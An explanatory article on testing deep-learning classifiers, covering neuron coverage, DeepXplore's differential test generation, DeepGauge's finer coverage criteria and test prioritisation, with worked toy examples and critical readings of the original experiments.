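# Coverage-Guided Test Generation and Test Prioritisation for Deep Neural Networks

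## Testing a classifier when labels are scarce

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Testing a classifier means running it on inputs and looking for the ones it gets wrong. This requires knowing the right answers, which usually means a person has to look at each input and label it. Collecting inputs takes less work than labelling them, so researchers have looked for ways to find a classifier's mistakes with few labels or none. Some methods generate new inputs, guided by how much of the network's internal activity the tests have exercised so far. Others rank unlabelled inputs so that people label the likely mistakes first.

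Much of this work goes back to three papers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed judging a test set by the share of a network's internal units it activates, and introduced a test generator designed to increase that share. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added several finer measures of internal activity. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) instead ranked inputs by how evenly the classifier spreads its output over the classes.

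Labelling can take a lot of work. Feng and colleagues report that more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries took about nine years to label ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Some labels also need an expert, and even the expert may struggle. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional has trouble telling a malicious program from a harmless one without running it. Labelling inputs at random also finds few mistakes when the network is accurate. One network in the DeepXplore experiments classifies handwritten digits with 98.96% accuracy on a standard set of 10,000 test images. That leaves 104 mistakes, so someone who labels 100 of those images at random should expect to find about one.

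### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's output, or activation, for a given input. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction only, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer.

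Take a picture with just two pixels, whose brightnesses *a* and *b* run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier should say whether the left pixel is lit, the right one, or both. Three hidden neurons will do:

- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output layer multiplies each hidden output by 3, which gives one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises *e* to each raw score and divides each result by their total. This gives the softmax vector, which has one non-negative score per class and sums to 1. For a picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the hidden outputs are 0.7, 0 and 0.1, the raw scores are 2.1, 0 and 0.3, and the softmax vector is (0.777, 0.095, 0.128). The predicted class is the one with the highest score, here "left". The arithmetic does not guarantee that a classifier is right 77.7% of the time when its top score is 0.777, although people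 often read these scores as probabilities.

A person chose the weights in this toy example, but a training algorithm sets them in a real network. The algorithm goes through labelled examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows when the correct class gets a low score.

### Why the code reveals so little

The two-pixel classifier could be written in about four lines of Python that multiply and add, clip at zero, multiply again and apply softmax. Every picture passes through all four lines. With different weights, and many more of them, much the same code could distinguish tumours from healthy tissue, well or badly. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes this as a shift from deduction to induction, because training infers a network's rules from data, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software.

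This is a problem for testers because they rely heavily on line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Ma and colleagues cite a European space-software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality. An image classifier could meet that requirement with one photograph. Pei and colleagues measured line coverage on fifteen networks. Ten random inputs covered 100% of the Python lines in every case, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. With neuron outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same ten inputs never pushed more than 33.1% of a network's neurons above a threshold of 0.75, and in the largest network they pushed only 0.3% above it.

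The experiment shows that line coverage is useless here, since it reaches its maximum before the testing has really begun. Pei and colleagues also take the result as evidence for their own measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. That goes too far, because a measure that still has room to rise may do so for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

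A ReLU is itself a branch, since it returns zero if the sum is negative. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepCheck, a tool that rewrites a network as a program with if-statements and searches for single pixels or pairs of pixels that can change the network's answer. On this view, neuron coverage with a threshold of zero requires only that the tests take the positive side of each ReLU branch at least once. Covering every combination of branches is infeasible, because a hundred ReLU neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, which is more than 10³⁰.

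### What ordinary software testing contributes

A coverage criterion divides a program's behaviour into items, such as lines or branches, and counts how many of them the tests have exercised. This is useful because a test can't reveal a bug without running the code that contains it. Pei and colleagues describe a program that misbehaves only on the input 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit number has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting that value, but a tester who notices that no test has run a branch can write one to reach it. Coverage identifies untested code, but it doesn't show that the code is correct once it has run.

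To judge whether a classifier's output is correct, a tester needs a test oracle. Programmers can usually work out the expected output from what the software is supposed to do. For a classifier, the standard oracle is a human label, and researchers have developed substitutes to avoid paying for one. One substitute is a second network trained for the same task. If the two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong. Another is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a change in the input should affect the output. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function. Since sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), a tester can catch a faulty sine routine without knowing the value of any sine. Similarly, a classifier should still label a photograph of a car as a car when the photograph is slightly darkened. These substitutes raise false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues rate false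 positives as rare in traditional testing and prevalent in machine learning.

Fuzzing runs a program on large amounts of random data to see whether it breaks. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from existing inputs, called seeds, and alters them at random. It keeps any altered input that reaches new code, then alters that input further. Fuzzing is appealing for ordinary software partly because detecting a crash requires no oracle. But classifiers rarely crash. A classifier still returns a class when given an image of pure static, so fuzzing a network is of little use without an oracle.

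Test prioritisation puts the most useful tests first, in case time or money runs out. Feng and colleagues give a small example with four tests and a program of eight statements. Test A runs statements 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8; B runs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8; C runs 1 to 4; D runs 5 to 8. Ranking by total coverage gives A, then B, then C and D in either order. Ranking by what each test adds gives A, then C and D in either order, because each covers one of the two remaining statements, and then B, which adds nothing. In ordinary software, a good order mostly saves time spent running tests. Running a trained classifier takes almost no time compared with labelling, so here a good order saves people's time.

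### Adequacy, generation and ordering

Researchers have used coverage of neural networks for three different purposes, which papers often conflate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, distinguishes them. Adequacy analysis assesses whether a given test set has exercised the network thoroughly enough. Test generation creates new inputs. Test optimisation, which includes prioritisation, determines which existing inputs are worth labelling.

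Coverage can be used to judge whether a test set is adequate, to generate tests, and to prioritise them, but success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Coverage is useful as an adequacy measure only if test sets with high coverage miss fewer weaknesses than sets with low coverage. A generator can find many mistakes even if coverage contributes nothing, for instance because it also searches directly for inputs on which two networks disagree. Prioritising inputs requires a score for each input, which an adequacy measure may not supply. For example, one DeepGauge criterion counts the neurons that have ranked among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test input. It can distinguish a varied test set from a monotonous one, but any single input puts exactly *k* neurons per layer in that group. As Feng and colleagues point out, every input therefore gets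 the same score, so the criterion cannot rank them.

Recent work still confuses estimating a classifier's accuracy with finding its mistakes. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs many of these measures through one interface, partly because practitioners have found the separate research prototypes hard to use. It motivates adequacy measures by the needs of a tester who has a large pool of inputs and a small labelling budget, and wants a subset that can "adequately evaluate the model". That could mean either goal. Estimating accuracy requires a subset that resembles the whole pool, whereas finding mistakes calls for one that is as unrepresentative as possible. Raw accuracy on such an unrepresentative subset will look far worse than accuracy in use.

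### Failing inputs and faults

The two-pixel classifier from earlier mislabels a dim picture with a = 0.45 and b = 0.40. Both pixels are faintly lit, so a person would label it "both". The hidden outputs are 0.05, 0 and 0, so the classifier answers "left", with a top score of only 0.37. This picture is a failing input, meaning a valid input whose predicted class is wrong. An image of static would not count as valid, because it has no right class.

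The network classifies no picture in which both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.5 as "both", because the third neuron stays at zero until the two brightnesses add up to more than 1. That constant is the fault, the underlying weakness that makes inputs fail. Changing it from 1 to 0.5 makes the network classify all these pictures correctly. A tester who had collected a thousand of these failing inputs would have found only one fault.

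A fault in a real network can rarely be traced to a single constant. Zhang and colleagues locate bugs in the training data, the training program or the underlying software framework. Ben Braiek and Khomh divide the possible sources into data and model, and each of those into conceptual and implementation flaws. Counting faults therefore requires judging which failing inputs belong together, and most evaluations skip this step. Guo and colleagues found that 36 studies of coverage-guided generators report the number of inputs or failing inputs generated, while nine examine the diversity of the errors. Pei and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate the number of failing inputs by making tiny changes to an image that already fails. The average percentage of faults detected, which Feng and colleagues use to compare test orderings, also treats each misclassified input as a separate fault.

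### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier changes its answer. Many of the methods for making one rely on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training holds the inputs fixed and uses gradients to adjust the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Ma and colleagues used four attacks in their evaluation, and Feng and colleagues used the same four:

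- FGSM (Fast Gradient Sign Method) moves every pixel by one small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss.
- BIM (Basic Iterative Method) repeats that move in smaller steps and clips the result so that it stays within ε of the original.
- JSMA (Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack) picks a wrong class in advance and changes pixels to raise its score while the other scores fall.
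- CW (Carlini/Wagner) treats the attack as an optimisation problem and searches for a very small change that still produces a wrong answer.

If an attack changes an image too little to notice, the original label still applies, so evaluators can use these attacks to produce thousands of failing inputs with known labels. But these inputs may not resemble the ones a classifier gets wrong in use. Zhang and colleagues separate adversarial inputs from natural ones for this reason, and note that adversarial inputs may rarely occur in practice. For one digit classifier, Feng and colleagues mixed 39,705 adversarial images with the 10,000 original test images, so about four in five were adversarial. A ranking method could do well on such a pool largely by detecting tampering, so the results on the original images are a better guide to ordinary mistakes.

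### The usual datasets and networks

Evaluations often use the same few datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is larger, and evaluations generally use a version with 1,000 classes.

The networks are mostly convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. LeNet is a family of early networks for reading digits. VGG stacks many convolutional layers, and ResNet adds shortcuts that let signals skip some of them. Guo and colleagues found LeNet in 50 studies, VGG in 44 and ResNet in 41. Their sizes vary widely. Pei and colleagues count 52 neurons in LeNet-1, 268 in LeNet-5, 16,168 in VGG-19 and 94,059 in ResNet-50. (Feng and colleagues give 42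 and 258 for the two LeNets, presumably because they leave out the ten output neurons.) Size also limits which experiments researchers can run. Ma and colleagues, for example, couldn't get JSMA to work on either of their ImageNet networks. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have had comparatively little attention. Most of the evidence about coverage therefore comes from image classifiers, and a good deal of it from networks with a few hundred neurons.

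## Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage together with DeepXplore, a program that alters existing inputs until several networks disagree about them, while also trying to raise neuron coverage. The search for disagreements could succeed without using neuron coverage, so the search and the measure need separate evidence.

### Counting active neurons

For a test set T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, the definition is:

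NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". That must be a slip, because Pei and colleagues write "for at least one input" when describing their experiments. *RobOT* (2021), which presents a later test generator, also defines a covered neuron as one that at least one test activates.

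The slip matters if anyone follows the formula literally. An example is the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, with a threshold of 0 and only its three hidden neurons counted. The picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 gives hidden outputs of 0.7, 0 and 0.1, so it covers h₁ and h₃. Its mirror image, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, covers h₂ and h₃. Together the two pictures cover all three neurons, so coverage is 100%. The printed formula would give 33%, because only h₃ is active for both pictures, and adding a test could never raise that score.

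The two tests reach full neuron coverage, but the classifier labels both pictures correctly, so the tests don't reveal the fault in h₃, whose constant makes the classifier mislabel dim pictures. The fault affects which pictures switch h₃ on, and neuron coverage measures only whether at least one test did.

Implementations also differ in what they count as an active neuron, so two tools can report different coverage for the same network and tests. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which uses neuron coverage as one of several signals for testing neurostimulation models, treats a neuron as active if its output is greater than or equal to the threshold. With ReLU neurons and a threshold of 0, that rule would make every neuron active for every input, because a ReLU never returns less than 0. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks*, a MATLAB implementation modelled on DeepXplore, rescales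 the outputs, averages them over positions in the image and takes the absolute value. In a convolutional network, a filter that responds strongly at only one position in a hundred then has an average of a hundredth of its peak, and may never pass the threshold.

### The threshold and the scaling

According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), the measure is based on the idea that a neuron shows its main behaviour when its output is above zero, which suggests a threshold of zero or slightly more. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0 for their main runs, 0.25 for the experiment that tests whether coverage helps, and 0.75 for the comparison with line coverage. Raising the threshold can only lower coverage, so readers can't compare percentages across these experiments.

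The choice of threshold makes a very large difference to neuron coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. At the threshold of 0 used in the main runs, DeepXplore reached 100% on the same three networks in about seven seconds, starting from nine images. The 100% figure excludes fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, because some neurons there are very hard to activate. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 has much the same problem as line coverage, which Pei and colleagues had criticised because a handful of random inputs was enough to max it out.

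Where a network's intermediate layers produce outputs in a different range from its final layers, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer before applying the threshold:

scaled output = (out − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the neurons in that layer for the current input. This makes one threshold usable throughout the network, but the threshold now applies to a neuron's output relative to the rest of its layer. The layer's most active neuron gets a 1 and its least active neuron a 0 on every input. The dim picture from the previous section, with a = 0.45 and b = 0.40, has hidden outputs of 0.05, 0 and 0, all far below the threshold of 0.75. After scaling they become 1, 0 and 0, so h₁ counts as active.

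A neuron's scaled output can also fall because another neuron in its layer became more active. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the hidden outputs are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which scale to 1, 0 and 1. Brightening both pixels by 0.3 changes the outputs to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which scale to 0.25, 0 and 1. h₁ outputs 0.2 in both cases, but at a threshold of 0.75 only the darker picture covers it. Scaled coverage therefore measures how active a neuron is compared with the rest of its layer, and gives little information about how strongly it responded.

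### Why active neurons might matter

Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to detect a particular feature by itself, so the number of active neurons roughly measures how many of the network's learned rules the tests have exercised. They illustrate this with a network that tells cars from faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. The network might mistake a clown for a car because of the red nose, and random testing would probably miss this error because few photographs contain clowns.

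However, the example doesn't quite support neuron coverage. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron, and a red car activates the red neuron. Once a test set contains both photographs, adding the clown doesn't increase coverage. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a tester who wants to cover cases like the clown needs a criterion that counts combinations of neurons.

Pei and colleagues also ran LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, on 100 pairs of MNIST images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits. In both groups, an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Same-digit pairs shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, and different-digit pairs shared 45.9. A same-digit pair therefore covers about 94 neurons (35%) and a different-digit pair about 121 (45%).

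Coverage therefore responds to variety, and a tester who had forgotten to include any sevens might notice that coverage was low. This result isn't surprising, because a network that classifies digits correctly has to respond differently to different digits. The experiment doesn't show whether coverage helps with the harder task of predicting which sevens the network will misread.

### How DeepXplore generates a test

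DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It uses their disagreements as its oracle, which removes the need for manual labels but can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. It also needs access to the networks' weights because it uses gradients to alter inputs.

The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed, an unlabelled input that every network assigns to the same class c.
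2. Choose one of the networks at random, and call it Fⱼ.
3. In each network, choose a neuron that no saved test has activated.
4. Compute how a small change to each part of the input would affect the objective below, and adjust the result so that the altered input stays realistic.
5. Move the input a step in that direction.
6. If the networks now disagree, save the input, record which neurons it activated and go on to the next seed. If they still agree, go back to step 3.

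The program cycles through the seeds until coverage reaches a target that the user has set.

The objective has two parts. The first rewards disagreement. With Fᵢ(x)[c] for the score that network i gives to class c, it is:

obj₁(x) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c]

This grows when the other networks become surer of class c and the chosen network becomes less sure. The weight λ₁ determines how much the search cares about lowering the chosen network's score compared with keeping the others' scores high. The second part is simply the output of the inactive neuron, obj₂(x) = fₙ(x). The search maximises the two together:

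obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

A larger λ₂ puts more weight on coverage, and setting it to 0 removes the coverage goal. Gradient ascent updates the input with x ← x + s · ∇ₓobj, where s is the step size. As in an adversarial attack, only the input changes.

Suppose the search is meant to activate h₃ in the two-pixel classifier, the threshold is 0.25, and the picture has a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The output of h₃ is 0.1, and brightening either pixel raises it at a rate of 1. If we ignore the disagreement goal, a step of 0.1 changes the picture to a = 1.0 and b = 0.3, which raises h₃ to 0.3, above the threshold.

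This doesn't work for h₂, which outputs 0 for the same picture. Changing either pixel slightly leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is also 0 and gives the search no direction. The same holds for any ReLU neuron that is fully off. With a threshold of 0, as in the main DeepXplore runs, the coverage term can therefore keep a newly active ReLU neuron on but can't activate one that is off. With a higher threshold, it can also strengthen neurons that are already weakly active.

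Step 6 also limits the influence of coverage. The search stops as soon as the networks disagree, whether or not the chosen neuron has become active. DeepXplore doesn't save an input that activates ten new neurons if the networks still agree.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

Step 4 is needed because unrestricted gradient ascent could turn a photograph into noise. Pei and colleagues used three rules for images. The lighting rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on whether the average gradient is positive or negative. The second rule restricts all changes to one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the camera. The third only darkens tiny patches, to imitate dirt on the lens.

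For Android apps, the program may add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but may not remove any, so that the app keeps working. For PDF files, it follows published restrictions on which of 135 features can change and in which direction.

The lighting rule discards nearly all the information in the gradient. An ImageNet photograph has many thousands of pixel values, each with its own gradient, but the rule uses them only to decide whether to brighten or darken the image. The coverage term therefore affects a step only if it reverses that decision. Pei and colleagues used only the lighting rule in their image experiments, except for a set of illustrative pictures.

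### A worked example in one dimension

Since the lighting rule moves an image along a line from dark to bright, a one-dimensional case isn't far from what the program does in practice. Let x be the input, and let two networks give class c the scores

F₁(x) = σ(2x) and F₂(x) = σ(2x − 1),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A network answers c when its score is above 0.5. F₁ does so for x above 0 and F₂ for x above 0.5, so they disagree only between those two boundaries.

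Start from the seed x = 1, with λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term. The scores are F₁ = 0.881 and F₂ = 0.731, so both networks answer c. Suppose the program chooses F₂ as the network that should drop the class. The objective is F₁ − F₂. At x = 1 the slope of F₁ is 0.210 and the slope of F₂ is 0.393, so the gradient is −0.183 and x moves left. With a step size of 1, the search goes like this:

| Step | x | F₁(x) | F₂(x) | Do the networks agree? |
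|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.731 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.817 | 0.837 | 0.653 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.781 | 0.568 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.726 | 0.494 | No |

The program saves x = 0.488 and moves on to the next seed. If it kept going, it would settle at x = 0.25, midway between the boundaries, where F₁ and F₂ are furthest apart (0.622 and 0.378). The stopping rule therefore tends to produce inputs that have just crossed a boundary, at least when the steps are small.

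Now suppose the program had chosen F₁ instead. The objective becomes F₂ − F₁, the gradient at x = 1 is +0.183, and x moves right. Both scores climb towards 1, so the networks agree more strongly. The search is for an input on which F₁ drops the class while F₂ keeps it, but no such input exists. The printed algorithm has no limit on the number of steps, so it would run forever on this seed. A practical version has to stop at some point, and may randomly choose F₂ on its next attempt.

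A larger λ₁ also solves the problem. With λ₁ = 2, the gradient of F₂ − 2F₁ at the seed is 0.393 − 0.420 = −0.027, so the search moves left. It finds a disagreement once x falls below 0.5, although the model that changes its prediction is F₂. Pei and colleagues found that the best λ₁ depended on the dataset. On MNIST, the time to the first disagreement fell from 0.28 seconds at λ₁ = 0.5 to 0.17 seconds at λ₁ = 3, whereas on ImageNet the fastest setting was λ₁ = 2.

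The example also shows why the method works poorly on similar networks. If the two boundaries were 0.01 apart, the search would have to find an input in that narrow gap. To test this limit, Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies of itself. When the copy's training set differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With a difference of 100 images, it took 616 steps on average, and with 10,000, it took 257. Changing the architecture by one filter per convolutional layer had a much greater effect, reducing the average to about 70 steps.

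### What the search found

Pei and colleagues evaluated DeepXplore on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: MNIST, ImageNet, camera frames from a Udacity driving challenge, PDF files and Android apps. The driving networks predict a steering angle, and the PDF and Android networks detect malware. Each run started from 2,000 seeds chosen at random from the test set.

| Dataset | Networks | Disagreements found, per network |
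|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Driving | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF malware | two, three and four hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android malware | three small networks | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

Running on a laptop, DeepXplore took less than a second on average to generate an input that made the networks disagree. In one case, a driving network steered left on the original frame and right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. In another, a PDF detector classified a malicious file as harmless after DeepXplore raised the file's size feature from 1 to 34 and its number of actions from 0 to 21.

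These are impressive numbers for a method that needs no labels. They count disagreements, however, and people didn't check each one to see which network was wrong or whether the altered input still had a clear right answer. It's also hard to credit them to neuron coverage. The main runs used a threshold of 0, at which the coverage term can't switch on a ReLU neuron, and gave the term a weight of just 0.1 for every dataset except the Android apps, where it was 0.5. (The weight isn't quite as low as it sounds, since a neuron's output can be much larger than a class score, which never exceeds 1.)

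The PDF results raise another doubt about neuron coverage. The full set of PDF test files already reached 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.75, and therefore at 0 as well, so adding tests could not have raised coverage at either threshold. Yet DeepXplore, starting from files in that set, still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements per network.

Pei and colleagues also report that, with a number of inputs equal to 1% of each test set, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons on average than randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. This shows that DeepXplore produces inputs with high coverage, which was one of its design goals, but not that high coverage is useful. Later studies have produced a good deal of evidence against its usefulness.

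### Does the coverage term help?

The best test of the coverage term is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure that part's effect. Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0) on 2,000 MNIST seeds, at a threshold of 0.25, and ran the comparison three times.

| Run | Coverage, without → with | "Diversity", without → with | Disagreements, without → with |
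|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. The three digit-recognition networks have 468 neurons in total, so if the percentage covers all three, the gain is about five or six neurons. The search reached nearly 70% coverage without this term, which suggests that DeepXplore's large lead over random inputs comes mostly from altering the images rather than from the coverage term.

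With the term included, the search also found between 10% and 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because a search that only maximises disagreement may keep finding the same underlying weakness. They cite the middle column of the table as evidence that small increases in coverage bring large increases in diversity.

But "diversity" here means the average L1 distance between the generated images and their seeds, where L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes at every pixel. This measure doesn't compare the generated images with one another, so ten identical images far from the seed would score higher than ten very different images close to it.

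The lighting rule makes this worse. The experiment used only this rule, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, except pixels that are already fully black or white. Distance from the seed therefore mostly measures how much brighter or darker the image became. If the values of an MNIST image's 784 pixels run from 0 to 1, a distance of 237.9 is an average change of 0.30 per pixel, and 283.3 is 0.36. On this reading, the coverage term made DeepXplore change the brightness somewhat more before the networks disagreed. It's hard to see why that should expose a wider range of faults.

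The differences are also not large compared with the variation between runs. Without the coverage term, diversity ranged from 170.8 to 237.9, and the first run without it scored well above the third run with it. Diversity was higher with the term in all three comparisons, so the term probably has some effect on the search results. Showing that this effect is useful would require sorting the disagreements by cause and counting the causes found with and without the term.

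In a separate timing experiment, Pei and colleagues also found that the time to the first disagreement rose on all five datasets as they raised λ₂ from 0.5 to 3. It went from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds on the PDF files. They describe 0.5 as the best setting, but they tested no lower value in that comparison.

In 2019, Pei and colleagues published a condensed version of the paper that keeps the argument for pursuing both goals but omits the ablation. They write that high neuron coverage alone "may not induce many erroneous behaviors", and that disagreement alone may find many instances of one root cause. The reasoning is plausible, but the only direct test of it in the original paper is the ablation, which measured the wrong kind of diversity.

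### Retraining on the generated inputs

One way to fix a network that fails on some inputs is to add those inputs to its training data. Pei and colleagues tried this with their three LeNets, adding 100 generated images to the original 60,000 and training for five more epochs, or passes through the data. They gave each new image the label that most of the networks had predicted, so nobody had to label the images by hand. They report that accuracy improved by 1–3% more on average than when they added the same number of randomly selected images or adversarial examples.

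It's unclear what these percentages refer to. The paper gives the three networks' accuracies as 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%. From those starting levels, even the weakest network can gain at most 1.67 percentage points on the same test images, so a 3-point lead isn't possible. Either the networks started this experiment with lower accuracy, or the gain was measured in some other way. The experiment also includes no images that DeepXplore generated with the coverage term switched off, so the benefit may come simply from adding images with altered brightness, which neither of the other two methods supplies.

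Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find corrupted training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST images and another on a copy in which 30% of the nines had the label 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as a nine and the second as a one. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method depends on the two networks disagreeing, so it needs a network trained on clean labels. Anyone who still has those labels could find the corrupted labels by comparing the two sets directly.

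## DeepGauge and finer measures of neuron activity

Ma and colleagues, who developed DeepGauge, considered neuron coverage too coarse because it applies the same threshold to every neuron. Within one network, some neurons' outputs stay close to a high average, while others vary widely around a low one. If a neuron's outputs average 0.02 and rarely differ much from that, a threshold of 0.2 leaves it permanently uncovered, however much it contributes to the network's answers.

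Ma and colleagues measured neuron coverage on ordinary test images and on adversarial ones, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Coverage was almost the same for both at every threshold, even though the adversarial images make the network fail. They concluded that a useful criterion needs to detect smaller differences in neuron activity. DeepGauge therefore replaces the shared threshold with a separate range for each neuron, based on the training data.

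### Inside and outside the training range

A tester finds these ranges by running the training inputs through the network and recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, called lowₙ and highₙ. Ma and colleagues call the interval between them the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. They reason that training determines what a neuron does, so outputs within the interval represent its main function and outputs outside it represent behaviour that training never exercised.

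DeepGauge would ideally use each neuron's full output distribution, but the paper considers this too computationally demanding. It instead uses the neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data, which are a crude substitute. A single unusual training image can stretch this range, and the "major function" region may then include values far from any that the training data produced.

K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach:

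KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of n's sections that contain out(n, x) for at least one x ∈ T) / (k · |N|)

The next two criteria deal with the corner cases. Let Upper be the set of neurons whose output exceeds highₙ for at least one test, and Lower the set whose output falls below lowₙ for at least one test. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both kinds of excursion, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper kind:

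NBC(T) = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2 · |N|)

SNAC(T) = |Upper| / |N|

Suppose a single neuron has a training range of 0 to 10 and k is 5, so the sections are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. Three tests produce outputs of 1.2, 3.7 and 11.5. The first two outputs land in different sections, so KMNC is 2/5. The third lies above the range, so NBC is 1/2 and SNAC is 1/1. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 1 reaches 100% after the first test.

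A ReLU neuron's output can't fall below 0, so its NBC can never exceed 1/2. Ma and colleagues found that SNAC was higher than NBC in most of their measurements, and suggested ReLU as the likely reason.

Finer measures can still miss a fault, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Its three hidden neurons each have a range of 0 to 1 if the training pictures include the extremes. With k = 5, the picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 and its mirror image together cover 5 of the 15 sections. The dim picture that the classifier gets wrong has hidden outputs of 0.05, 0 and 0, which all fall in the lowest sections. The first two pictures have already covered these sections. Adding the failing input therefore leaves KMNC, NBC and SNAC unchanged.

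Raising k to 50 would put the output of 0.05 in a new section, but many correctly classified pictures would reach new sections too. A single test can cover at most one section per neuron, so a large k makes KMNC depend heavily on the number of tests. Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 and 10,000. With k = 10,000, their 5,000 original ImageNet images couldn't have scored above 50%, however varied they were.

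### The most active neurons in a layer

DeepGauge also has two criteria that compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Writing topₖ(x, i) for the k most active neurons in layer i, the definition is:

TKNC(T, k) = |⋃ topₖ(x, i), over all tests x ∈ T and all layers i| / |N|

Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) counts distinct combinations of these neurons across the l layers of the network:

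TKNP(T, k) = |{(topₖ(x, 1), …, topₖ(x, l)) : x ∈ T}|

The table shows the outputs of a layer with four neurons for three tests.

| Test | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Top 1 | Top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | n₁ | n₁, n₂ |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | n₁ | n₁, n₃ |
| C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | n₁ | n₁, n₂ |

With k = 1, TKNC is 1/4 and there is one pattern; with k = 2, TKNC is 3/4 and there are two. Tests A and C share a pattern even though test C produces much larger outputs, because ranking neurons discards the size of their outputs. If n₁'s output of 3.0 is higher than any it produced in training, SNAC will register test C as unusual but TKNC won't.

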